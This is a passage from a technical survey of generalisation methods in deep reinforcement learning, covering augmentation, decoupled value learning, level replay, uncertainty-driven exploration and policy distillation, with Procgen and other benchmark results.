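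The trial does support the Procgen finding that no augmentation is best everywhere. Overlays helped most with image noise, and shifts helped most with camera angles, so the better choice for each model was the one that resembled the kind of change it handled worst. Combining the two was worse than using the better one alone, and the CoinRun trials had also found little benefit in combining several methods. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling*, however, argues for combinations because they make the training images more diverse.

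### Augmentation depends on what the designer knows

An augmentation encodes the designer's beliefs about what is irrelevant, and if those beliefs are wrong, the agent learns something false. In a game where a character must step away from a falling rock, the correct action is "right" when the rock is on the left. Mirroring the image puts the rock on the right but leaves the stored action as "right", so training on the mirrored screen teaches the agent to step under the rock. DrAC does not prevent this, because its penalties also train the agent to behave the same way on both screens. The designer could swap "left" and "right" in the action as well, but that is valid only if the rest of the game is symmetrical. In CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, the swapped examples would be consistent but would never occur in a test.

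Lee and colleagues expect random convolutions to fail when good and bad objects differ only in colour. They tested an agent on a CoinRun level with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. It succeeded, but they note that it could have told the coins apart by location. Random convolutions are safer when the task is to match colours. If a red key opens a red door, for example, a random convolution recolours both in the same way, so they still match.

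Some methods try to find the irrelevant details automatically. TLDA, for instance, estimates which pixels strongly affect the agent's output and alters only the others. This protects whatever the agent already relies on. If a CoinRun agent ignores the coin and runs to the right, TLDA would presumably alter the coin's pixels. Ordinary crops and colour changes would not correct this agent either, since the coin stays next to the right-hand wall in every altered image.

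An agent cannot learn new dynamics from recoloured images. If every jump in the training data moves the character four squares, it still moves four squares when the images are converted to greyscale. To augment the dynamics, the designer has to calculate where the character would have landed under different gravity. Context sample enhancement does this kind of calculation with known equations.

Lee and colleagues found that randomly scaling an agent's observations during training helped it cope with changed physics. In CartPole and Hopper, where the agent receives positions and speeds instead of images, they multiplied each number by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Over three runs, the agents did better with unfamiliar masses in both tasks, and in CartPole also with unfamiliar forces and pole lengths. The scaling probably made the policy less dependent on exact measurements, so it tolerated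 some change in how the body moved. However, the agents never trained with a heavier body, and two tasks are too few to tell how far this tolerance extends.

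## Trials of changed value learning and level selection

Data augmentation changes the images an agent learns from. Other trials change how the agent estimates values, or which levels it plays during training, without altering the images.

PPO agents that learn from images usually use one network for both the policy and the value function. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing a network in this way causes overfitting.

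### Two levels that start alike

Their example comes from the Procgen game Ninja, where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal to its right. Two training levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The best action is the same in both. But a trained PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screen has a value of 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 in the first level and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51 in the second.

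The rest of the level is off screen, so nothing relevant in view explains this difference. The network can predict both values accurately only if it recognises the level, for instance by associating black backgrounds with higher values. That association is useless in new levels, but a policy that shares the network's layers may learn to depend on it.

Raileanu and Fergus tracked the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels as it played through a Ninja level. The estimates rose almost in a straight line, as the true value does, so they apparently reflected how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels generalised better, but its estimates did not rise in a straight line. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had higher test scores and also larger value errors. This correlation is weak evidence because a larger training set is harder to memorise and would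 improve generalisation anyway. Changing the value learning while keeping the same 200 levels is a better test.

### Separate networks and an adversary

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that sharing network parameters between the policy and the value function was critical on Procgen. Agents with fully separate networks made no visible progress in many games. The policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, whereas value errors give the network a steadier signal for learning useful features.

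Raileanu and Fergus therefore replaced the value signal with a different one. In their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), a separate value network estimates returns, and the agent uses these to calculate an advantage Â for each action it took. The policy network outputs action probabilities and its own prediction A(s, a) of the advantage. It maximises:

PPO's clipped objective + entropy bonus − 0.25 × average of (A(s, a) − Â)²

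The value network's errors never directly change the policy network's weights. The advantage is a safer target for the policy network than the value because it compares actions within a state. In either Ninja level, wasting one step lowers the expected return by about 0.01, so the policy network can predict this difference without recognising the level.

A second version, IDAAC, also removes cues about elapsed time. A small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two screens from one episode and guesses which screen came first. If D is the probability it gives to the correct order, the policy network tries to minimise:

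−½ ln D − ½ ln(1 − D)

This is 1.20 when D is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when D is 0.5, which is equivalent to a random guess. Features that contain no information about the order of screens should also contain little about how many steps remain.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

Cobbe and colleagues proposed a different solution, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the agent trains separate policy and value networks with PPO. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network also learns to predict values through an extra output, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were. The policy network still learns features useful for predicting values, but learning them interferes less with the policy.

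The split also lets the agent reuse data more for one task than for the other. One pass over each batch was nearly always enough for the policy, while the benefit of extra passes in the auxiliary phase levelled off only at about six. Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster, and tested it on the same unlimited supply of levels it trained on. Raileanu and Fergus later compared it with their own methods on unseen levels, using the easy protocol and ten runs per game:

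| Method | Training return, % of PPO | Test return, % of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| DrAC, augmentation chosen by the bandit | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better than DAAC in training but worse in testing, as expected from the memorisation argument, because PPG's policy network still learns value features. In Climber, an extreme case, PPG and IDAAC both scored 10.2 in training, but on new levels PPG scored 2.8 and IDAAC 8.3. The adversary contributed little, since IDAAC's average is only 1.4 points above DAAC's and the standard deviations are about 6.

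These are the test returns for seven of the games:

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 14.3 | 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 47.2 | 37.0 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Climber | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

IDAAC's average owes a lot to BigFish and Plunder, and its median gain over PPO across the 16 games is about 36%. (Averaging the ratios of the published scores for individual games gives IDAAC 176% of PPO's return rather than 163.7%, so small differences between methods should not be taken too seriously.)

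Raileanu and Fergus also tested the parts of DAAC separately. An agent with two networks whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages did worse than DAAC on new levels, as did an agent with a single network that predicted both. Separating the networks and predicting advantages therefore both seem to matter, but they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. They expect the adversary to help most in games where the agent sees only part of the level and has to reach a goal. In BigFish and Plunder, the agent does not have to travel to a goal, so the Ninja example probably does not explain the largest gains.

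The top two teams for generalisation in the 2020 Procgen contest both used variants of PPG, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). One team, Gamma, added augmented images in the auxiliary phase but left a good share of the frames unaltered to keep the policy stable. Gamma also found that an agent that always took its most probable action could get stuck repeating a useless move, while one that sampled its actions tended to die early. Ghosh and colleagues' theory describes the same trade-off.

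### Q-learning on Procgen

Q-learning has no separate policy network to protect from the value function. In the original Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with the Q-learning algorithm Rainbow, which learned almost nothing with its default settings. Rainbow improved greatly when eight parallel workers averaged their gradients, which suggests that the variety of levels had made its updates too noisy. It then clearly beat PPO in several games but still did poorly in others, and Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why. Both agents trained and played on the full range of levels, so the comparison mainly shows how well they learn, not how well they generalise from a few levels. How a Q-learning agent explores also affects its results.

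Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe one way that Q-values can become too high. Suppose moving right in state s earns a reward of 1 and leads to a similar-looking state s′. Raising the Q-value of "right" in s also raises it in s′, because the network treats the two states alike. The maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is then likely to pick "right" again, which raises the target further. If the agent keeps replaying this move, its value can climb towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, even if no further reward follows.

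After a positive reward, their method excludes the action just taken when it calculates the target. It also trains several networks, each of which evaluates an action that another has chosen, and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. Excluding the repeated action could introduce an error of its own when repeating it is best, as when a fish has several meals in a row to its right.

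Chen and colleagues also used the easy protocol and compared their agents' normalised test scores with the published PPO results:

| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Controlled Q-learning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The gains were largest in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. The results show that Q-learning can compete with plain PPO on unseen levels. However, the table includes neither PPG nor IDAAC, and it does not show which changes helped.

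### The lasting effect of early data

A reinforcement learning agent's training data changes as the agent improves. Early in training, it sees mostly the start of each level, and its value estimates are poor. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this early experience permanently harms the agent.

They first tested the idea on image classification, where they could control the data exactly. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, the network trained either on a small but growing share of the images or on labels that were wrong at first and gradually became correct. It then trained on the full, correct dataset for another 1,500 passes. Its final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but its accuracy on new images was considerably lower than that of a network trained on the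 full, correct dataset throughout.

Igl and colleagues propose that networks reuse old features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. To test this, they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Moderately useful features lowered final test accuracy markedly, while nearly useless ones did little lasting harm. This result also makes it unlikely that the network had lost its ability to learn.

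Their remedy, ITER, periodically trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the agent's current policy and value estimates. The new network then replaces the old one and continues training. It behaves like the old network on familiar screens but doesn't keep the features that network learned early in training. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels and five runs each, ITER raised the average test score of PPO and of agents that already had weight decay and an information bottleneck. In Climber, the test score rose but the training score did not, as the explanation predicts. In BigFish, both rose, so faster learning may account for part of the gain in test score.

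### Loss of plasticity

Changing data can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Unlike overfitting, loss of plasticity lowers the training score as well as the test score. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested for this loss in PPO agents in a small grid world and in CoinRun. Each agent trained for ten rounds, starting with 100 levels. In separate versions of the experiment, the researchers replaced the old levels with 100 new ones each round, added 100 new levels to the old ones, or rearranged the image in a new way.

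When new levels replaced the old ones, agents that kept their weights between rounds had lower training scores than agents that started each round from random weights. This is surprising because all the levels came from the same generator, so earlier practice should have helped. When levels accumulated in the grid world, agents that kept their weights benefited from earlier rounds in training, but they generalised worse than those that restarted from random weights.

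Several remedies from other kinds of learning failed. One of them, *plasticity injection*, which adds fresh weights to the final layer, did worse in the grid world than no remedy. The most successful remedy multiplied every weight by 0.999999 after each update and added a millionth of a newly drawn random weight. It worked best when combined with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside each layer. Layer normalisation alone restored the training scores but had inconsistent effects on the test scores.

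Large weights and inactive units tended to accompany the loss of plasticity, but this does not show that they cause it. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) say the causes are still not clearly identified. They link the loss in PPO to how widely the agent's actions vary when it controls continuous movements.

### When PPO stops improving

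An agent may also stop improving even though its network can still learn. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) treats each round of PPO updates as one step of stochastic optimisation. Each step follows an estimate of the best direction, which is noisy because it comes from a limited batch of experience, and the step's length is how far the policy moves in that round. If the steps are too long for the amount of noise, the policy keeps jumping around the best point without settling there.

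They tested this on a simulated walking task with 512 different robot bodies. When an agent had stopped improving, they shortened its update steps by keeping its policy closer to earlier versions. The agent immediately resumed learning and reached the level of agents trained with short steps from the start. Lengthening the steps lowered its performance again. A network that had lost its plasticity would be unlikely to recover so easily.

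Running more copies of the environment in parallel gives PPO a larger batch in each round, which makes the direction of its updates more reliable. The larger batch also makes the updates smaller relative to the amount of experience collected. Beukman and colleagues recommend dividing it into more minibatches of the usual size and keeping the learning rate the same.

They then trained agents on Kinetix, a generator of two-dimensional physics tasks. With the earlier default settings, agents stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million parallel environments, 512 times the earlier number, running on 128 graphics processors, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps. The evaluation used a fixed random sample of tasks from the training generator, so it tested broad competence within one distribution. Beukman and colleagues analysed only tasks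 that give frequent rewards, and they do not claim that the explanation holds where rewards are rare. The result is also weak evidence about standard Procgen scores, since the easy protocol stops after 25 million steps.

### Choosing the next level

The Kinetix agents trained on tasks chosen by a method that favoured those they solved about half the time. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) had already applied a similar idea in *Prioritized Level Replay* to games that generate levels from seeds. Their method requires only the ability to reload a chosen level, not a measure of difficulty or control over the generator.

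Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) scores each level after the agent plays it, using the average absolute value of the advantage estimates over the episode. This measures how wrong the value function was. The error is small on levels the agent always fails, because it learns to expect no reward there, and also on levels it always solves. The largest errors should come from levels that the agent has only begun to solve.

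PLR ranks the levels by score, with 1 for the largest error, and turns the ranks into probabilities:

P_score(i) = (1/rank of i)^(1/β) / sum over levels j of (1/rank of j)^(1/β)

A score goes out of date as the agent improves, so a second distribution favours levels that the agent has not played recently:

P_stale(i) = episodes since level i / sum over levels j of episodes since level j

The probability of replaying level i combines the two:

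P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_score(i) + ρ P_stale(i)

For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both β and ρ to 0.1. With three levels and invented scores, the calculation gives:

| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | P_score | P_stale | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.904 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| C | 0.1 | 28 | 0.00002 | 0.70 | 0.070 |

The agent trains mostly on level A until A's score falls below B's. It is more likely to replay level C than B, even though C's score is lower, because C's score is the oldest. Early in training, the agent also spends many episodes on levels it has never played, and replays become more common as fewer unplayed levels remain.

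On Procgen's easy protocol, with ten runs per game, PPO with PLR averaged 128.3% of the test return of PPO with uniformly random levels. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, again raised the average considerably, and the median gain was about 9%. On hard levels, the average gain was 35%. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that choosing levels by score alone or by staleness alone was considerably worse than choosing them at random.

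Jiang and colleagues found that PLR moved from easy levels to hard ones in two MiniGrid environments where they knew each level's difficulty, although in the hardest setting it needed about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. In that setting, an agent with PLR and 6,000 training levels did better in testing than an agent that drew levels at random from all four billion. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used PLR to choose starting points and episode lengths inside a world model learned from fixed data, and their agents outperformed earlier methods on unseen levels of Procgen games.

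PLR changes only the choice of levels, so it is easy to combine with other methods. PLR with DrAC's augmentation raised the average test return on easy Procgen levels to 176.4% of PPO's. Dodgeball accounts for 32 of the 76 extra percentage points. In that game, PPO scored 1.7, PLR 1.8, DrAC 5.1 and the combination 10.3. The combination's median gain across games was about 21%.

Combining PLR with PPG was less successful. In a trial on ten Procgen games, *Syllabus* (2024) found that PPG with PLR did worse than PPG with random levels when the value network made one pass over each batch, and equally well when it made three. The suggested explanation is that the value network had trained too little, so its errors were a poor guide to which levels the agent could still learn from.

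## Trials of uncertainty-driven exploration

Prioritized Level Replay changes which level an agent plays next. Once a level has started, the agent's own actions determine what it learns about. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these choices also affect how well the agent does in new environments. An agent that has found the best route through its training levels has no reason to learn what happens elsewhere. In a new level, however, it may start elsewhere, or end up there after a mistake. (The first author is Yiding Jiang. It was Minqi Jiang who worked on Prioritized Level Replay.)

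### A grid where only the start changes

The smallest example is a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right corner. Reaching the goal earns 2 points and ends the episode, and every other move loses 0.04 points. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and nothing else changes. The best possible return is 1.88 from the training start and 1.72 from the test start. An agent that never finds the goal loses 10 points by the time the episode ends at 250 steps.

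The agent learns by Q-learning with a table, so it has no network whose features could generalise well or badly. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One is ε-greedy exploration, the usual rule of sometimes acting at random, here with probability ε. The other is count-based exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c √( ln t / N(s, a) )

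N(s, a) counts how often the agent has chosen a in square s, t is the total number of steps, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action the agent has tried 4 times gets ten times the bonus of one it has tried 400 times.

The researchers tried ten settings of each method, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and kept the setting with the best average test return. Both methods quickly reached the optimal return from the training start. From the test start, the count-based agents reliably followed an optimal route. The ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely between runs, even though their best setting made 90% of their actions random. Random moves tend to keep an agent near where it started, whereas the count-based bonus encourages it to go to squares it has rarely visited.

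Count-based exploration did best from the new start. Two methods that learn from whole episodes, a policy-gradient method and Sarsa(λ), also beat ε-greedy Q-learning there, although they explored just as simply as it did. Q-learning passes information about the reward back one step at a time, so it learns slowly about squares it seldom visits.

A second grid, of 7 × 7 squares, tests changed dynamics. The start and goal stay the same, but in the test a gust of wind has a 40% chance of blowing the agent two squares down. The results were similar. The count-based agents had never experienced wind and could not plan for it, but they had already learned what to do in the squares where it dropped them.

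### How EDE measures what the agent does not know

Video games have too many screens for an agent to count visits to each one, so Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), uses the network's uncertainty instead. It has to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little experience and can be reduced by exploring, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects. In the Ninja example of Raileanu and Fergus, two levels start with scenes that match in the relevant details but have different values because one level takes longer to finish. An agent that cannot tell which level it is in will always be unsure of the value, and revisiting the scene does not reduce that uncertainty.

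EDE extends QR-DQN, a form of Q-learning that predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. The network represents each action's distribution by 200 *quantiles*. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the return that 90% of outcomes fall below. The average of an action's quantiles is its Q-value.

The network has one set of convolutional layers, followed by five heads that each predict all the quantiles. The heads start from different random weights and train on different batches of experience. Their predictions should become similar for situations the agent has visited often and differ for the rest.

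Write θᵢⱼ for head i's prediction of quantile j, θ̄ⱼ for the average of that quantile over the M heads, and Q for the average of θ̄ⱼ over the N quantiles. The two uncertainties are:

epistemic: σ²_epi = (1/NM) × sum over i and j of (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

aleatoric: σ²_ale = (1/N) × sum over j of (θ̄ⱼ − Q)²

The first measures how much the heads disagree about the same quantile. The second measures how widely the returns themselves vary, according to the heads' average prediction. An invented case with two heads and two quantiles is enough to show the difference:

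| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Q-value | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 and 8 | 4 and 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 2 and 4 | 8 and 10 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

For "left", the quantile averages are 3 and 9. Each prediction is 1 away from its average, so the epistemic uncertainty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Both averages are 3 away from the Q-value of 6, so the aleatoric uncertainty is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. For "right", the averages are 5 and 7, the epistemic uncertainty is 9 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 1. The total is 10 for both actions, so an agent that used the total could not distinguish between them.

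During training, EDE takes the action with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + φ σ_epi(s, a)

With φ = 1, "left" is worth 6 + 1 = 7 and "right" is worth 6 + 3 = 9, so the agent goes right, where its heads disagree most.

Once the agent plays well, it might see too little of the less useful parts of its levels, and the network could forget them. EDE therefore runs 64 parallel copies of the agent, called actors, each with a different bonus. Actor k, numbered from 0 to 63, replaces φ with φλ^(1 + αk/63). Jiang and colleagues set φ to 30, λ to 0.6 and α to 7, so the multiplier falls from 18 for the first actor to 0.5 for the last. Some actors keep exploring widely while others mostly aim for reward, and all add to the same store of experience.

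### EDE on Procgen and Crafter

Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on all 16 Procgen games under the easy protocol, with five runs per game. Its median normalised test score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. EDE also beat IDAAC, the PPO-based method with separate policy and value networks, on both measures, and had a similar mean. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE's settings only on BigFish, whereas the IDAAC results used settings tuned for each game.

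The average hides large differences between games:

| Game | PPO, training | EDE, training | PPO, test | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 46.9 | 24.9 | 49.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

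EDE's test score was higher than PPO's in eight games and lower in the other eight. In BigFish and Dodgeball, EDE learned far more in training and kept over 80% of its training score on new levels, compared with 40% and 30% for PPO. In Climber, it gained three points in training and almost nothing in testing, so wider exploration evidently does not stop an agent from memorising its training levels.

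Chaser, Heist, Maze and Miner remained much harder for EDE and other value-based methods than for policy-gradient methods. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the long-term planning these games require. In Miner, EDE barely learned the training levels, so its test score there is weak evidence about transfer.

Exploration could raise test scores in two ways. It could teach the agent about situations that matter only in new levels, as in the grid, or help it learn its training levels faster. The second explanation probably accounts for part of EDE's gain, because in many Procgen games, earlier algorithms with higher training scores also had higher test scores. The Procgen results do not show how large that part is.

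On Crafter, where every episode takes place in a new world, EDE drew a random value for each action from a normal distribution centred on its Q-value, with a spread proportional to σ_epi, and took the action with the highest draw. These are the scores after a million steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 4.3 |
| PPO | 4.6 |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game | 10.0 |
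| EDE | 11.7 |
| LSTM-SPCNN, a specialised network | 12.1 |

The specialised network had about a hundred times as many parameters. Jiang and colleagues built EDE on an existing Rainbow implementation and say they changed only the exploration. But their listed settings also include a different way of predicting return distributions, batches twice as large, and no prioritised sampling of past experience, so exploration may not explain the whole improvement. Faster learning alone could also raise a Crafter score.

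### Seeking the wrong uncertainty

The most informative comparisons changed one part of EDE at a time. Basing the bonus on total instead of epistemic uncertainty considerably lowered both training and test scores on Procgen. Two older methods that respond to total uncertainty, Bootstrapped DQN and an ensemble of ordinary deep Q-networks with a similar bonus, did worse than a plain deep Q-network with ε-greedy exploration. Both are competitive on Atari, where an agent plays one game with nearly identical episodes and doesn't have to infer which level it is in.

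Giving every actor the same epistemic bonus lowered EDE's score, and removing the bonus lowered it more. Repeating a random action for several steps, which takes an agent further from its usual path, helped QR-DQN only slightly. NoisyNet, which adds trainable noise to the network's weights, did better than the other alternatives but worse than EDE.

Jiang and colleagues looked for other reasons why Q-learning does badly on Procgen. Trained on a single level, a deep Q-network learned about as fast as PPO, so its difficulty arises when it learns many levels together. Giving the network the identity of the current training level did not help it learn. These results make exploration a more plausible explanation, although they do not rule out others.

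The main practical drawback is slower training, since each step with five heads takes about 2.5 times as long as with QR-DQN. In a smaller trial on eight games, with one run each, three heads did about as well as five, and using three would reduce the step time to about 1.7 times that of QR-DQN.

### Exploring at test time

A solved level of Maze or Heist is worth 10 points, so EDE's average test returns of 3.4 on Maze and 1.5 on Heist mean it solved about 34% and 15% of new levels. ExpGen, a method by Zisselman and colleagues that also explores during the test, solved 83% and 74%.

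ExpGen builds on Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP, which treats a new level as a problem with hidden information. Their earlier method, LEEP, chooses randomly among its policies' preferred actions when these differ, but random steps may explore little of a maze. ExpGen instead trains a separate policy solely to explore.

The exploring policy receives no game reward. At each step, it earns

log of the distance from the current screen to its k-th nearest earlier screen in the same episode

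with each screen shrunk to 21 × 21 pixels to save computation. Standing still or retracing its steps earns little, so the policy learns to visit as many different places as possible. It has a memory, because it needs to know where it has been. In Maze, it visits every square it can reach except the goal, which would end the episode and stop the rewards.

Zisselman and colleagues found that exploring transfers to new levels much better than seeking the game's reward. The table gives the generalisation gaps after training on 200 levels:

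| Game | Gap when exploring (%) | Gap when seeking reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

The gaps could have been small merely because the policy explored badly, so the researchers compared it with hand-designed explorers, such as one that always follows the maze wall on the same side. They found that the policy was close to optimal in training. They suggest that the game's reward leads the agent to one specific behaviour per level, which it can memorise, whereas exploration is too varied to memorise easily.

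ExpGen also trains several ordinary reward-seeking agents. In a test level, ExpGen takes an action if these agents agree on it, and otherwise follows the exploring policy until they agree again. With plain PPO, ExpGen beat the previous best success rate of 66% in Maze and set new best scores in Heist and Jumper. Combined with IDAAC, it set a new best for the whole suite.

EDE uses exploration before the test to fill gaps in the agent's knowledge. ExpGen has the agent explore during the test when gaps remain, which is useful only if exploring does little harm. That is true of a detour in Maze, but a self-driving car that is unsure about a junction cannot safely try every exit.

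### Reachable and unreachable situations

In the 5 × 5 grid, the agent can walk from the training start to the test start during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state *reachable*, meaning that some sequence of actions has a nonzero probability of leading there from a training start. An agent that acts optimally in every reachable state will also act optimally in any test that starts in one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent could meet it by memorising the right action for every square. Standard Procgen tests use unreachable states, because they take place in new levels with layouts that no action in a training level can produce.

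Weltevrede and colleagues tested both cases in a small version of MiniGrid's Four Rooms, in which the agent must reach a goal through the doorways between rooms. They trained deep Q-networks on 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps, with 100 runs per setting. The agents began by acting at random, and the probability of a random action fell steadily over the first 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the setting. The agents kept all their experience, so a slower fall gave them more varied data.

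More exploration hardly changed the training score, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally. It also raised the test score, both from new starting points in familiar layouts and in new layouts. In a second experiment, agents replayed rare and common situations equally often. Their test scores kept improving for a million steps, while the scores of agents with ordinary replay began to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration ended and routine play made up a growing share of the data.

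To find out why exploration helped in new layouts, the researchers froze all but the last layer of each trained network and retrained that layer on data from near-optimal routes. The agents quickly recovered their old test scores, including the advantage of those that had explored more, so the frozen layers must have contained features that work in new layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues see some tension between this result and the claim by Jiang and colleagues that exploration has benefits beyond better features. Both can be right, because the agents in the 5 × 5 grid used a table, which has no features, so exploration must help them in another way. A network could still learn better features from varied data as well.

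In the later study that introduced *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede and colleagues offer a reason why exploration can improve features. They trained agents in a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks starts the agent on a different arm and has a different background colour. On the shortest routes, each colour always goes with the same correct action. For example, if the agent starts on the northern arm and the background is blue, the correct action on every blue screen is "down". An agent that sees only these screens may learn to rely on the colour. An agent that explores the other arms first will also see blue screens where the correct action is "left" or "up", so colour alone no longer indicates what to do. Exploration then works like data augmentation, except that nobody has to decide in advance that colour is irrelevant.

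PPO needs data from its current policy, so it cannot simply learn from a store of old exploratory moves. Explore-Go instead starts each episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps, then PPO takes over and trains only on what follows. In the cross-shaped grid, Explore-Go learned more slowly than plain PPO but did much better with new background colours.

On Procgen, with up to 200 exploratory steps per episode and five runs per game, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 games. It may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and may have hurt in Chaser and Ninja. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent barely moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring policy was too weak to reach interesting new places in the other games. The exploratory steps also used up part of the training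 budget, leaving less data for PPO. The explanation behind Explore-Go is persuasive in a grid with four colours, but these results provide little evidence that it matters in larger games.

### Copying a trained agent several times

Varied data can also help after training. In *policy distillation*, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained agent (the teacher). ITER does this repeatedly during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues instead distil a finished agent into several students and average their outputs (*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

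They analysed a case where the test environments are transformed versions of the training environments. In their main example, a robot arm has to reach a central target. In training, its shoulder is at one of four positions around the target, 90° apart, and in testing it can be at any angle. If the teacher is optimal in training, the bound on the students' performance has this form:

optimal test return − students' test return ≤ K ( κC₁ + C₂/√N )

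N is the number of students, and κ measures how far a test transformation can be from the nearest one in training. K depends on the discount factor and on how sharply rewards, transitions and actions change between similar states. C₁ and C₂ depend mainly on the network and the data. Quadrupling the number of students halves the second term, but the first term shrinks only if training covers the transformations better.

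The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and very smooth environments. One condition is γL_T(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_T and L_π limit how fast the next state and the policy's action can change as the current state changes. If γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, then L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy's action could hardly change with the state. The bound is best treated as a guide to what might help. The researchers then tested its suggestions on ordinary networks, with 20 runs per setting. The values of κ in the table assume plain rotations in two dimensions.

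| Shoulder angles in training | κ | Students | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

Doubling the number of training angles from four to eight helped more than using 100 students, but it required new training environments. In a harder version, where the arm's starting pose also varied, Weltevrede and colleagues collected extra data in the existing environments. Poses chosen to complete the symmetry raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.48, and random poses raised it to 0.49. A developer may therefore benefit from wider coverage without knowing the symmetry.

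They also tried distillation in Four Rooms, which has no obvious symmetry of this kind. The teacher, a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go for eight million steps, scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in new layouts. An ensemble of ten students reached 0.84 in new layouts. More students and more varied data each improved the test score, and collecting the Explore-Go data for distillation took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

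Varied data helped only if the students learned the right actions from it. One dataset mixed the teacher's episodes with those of a purely exploratory policy. It worked well for distillation, where the students learned the teacher's action probabilities in every state. *Behaviour cloning*, where they copied the recorded actions, did badly because half of those actions came from the exploratory policy, which was not trying to reach the goal.

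### Agents that cannot explore

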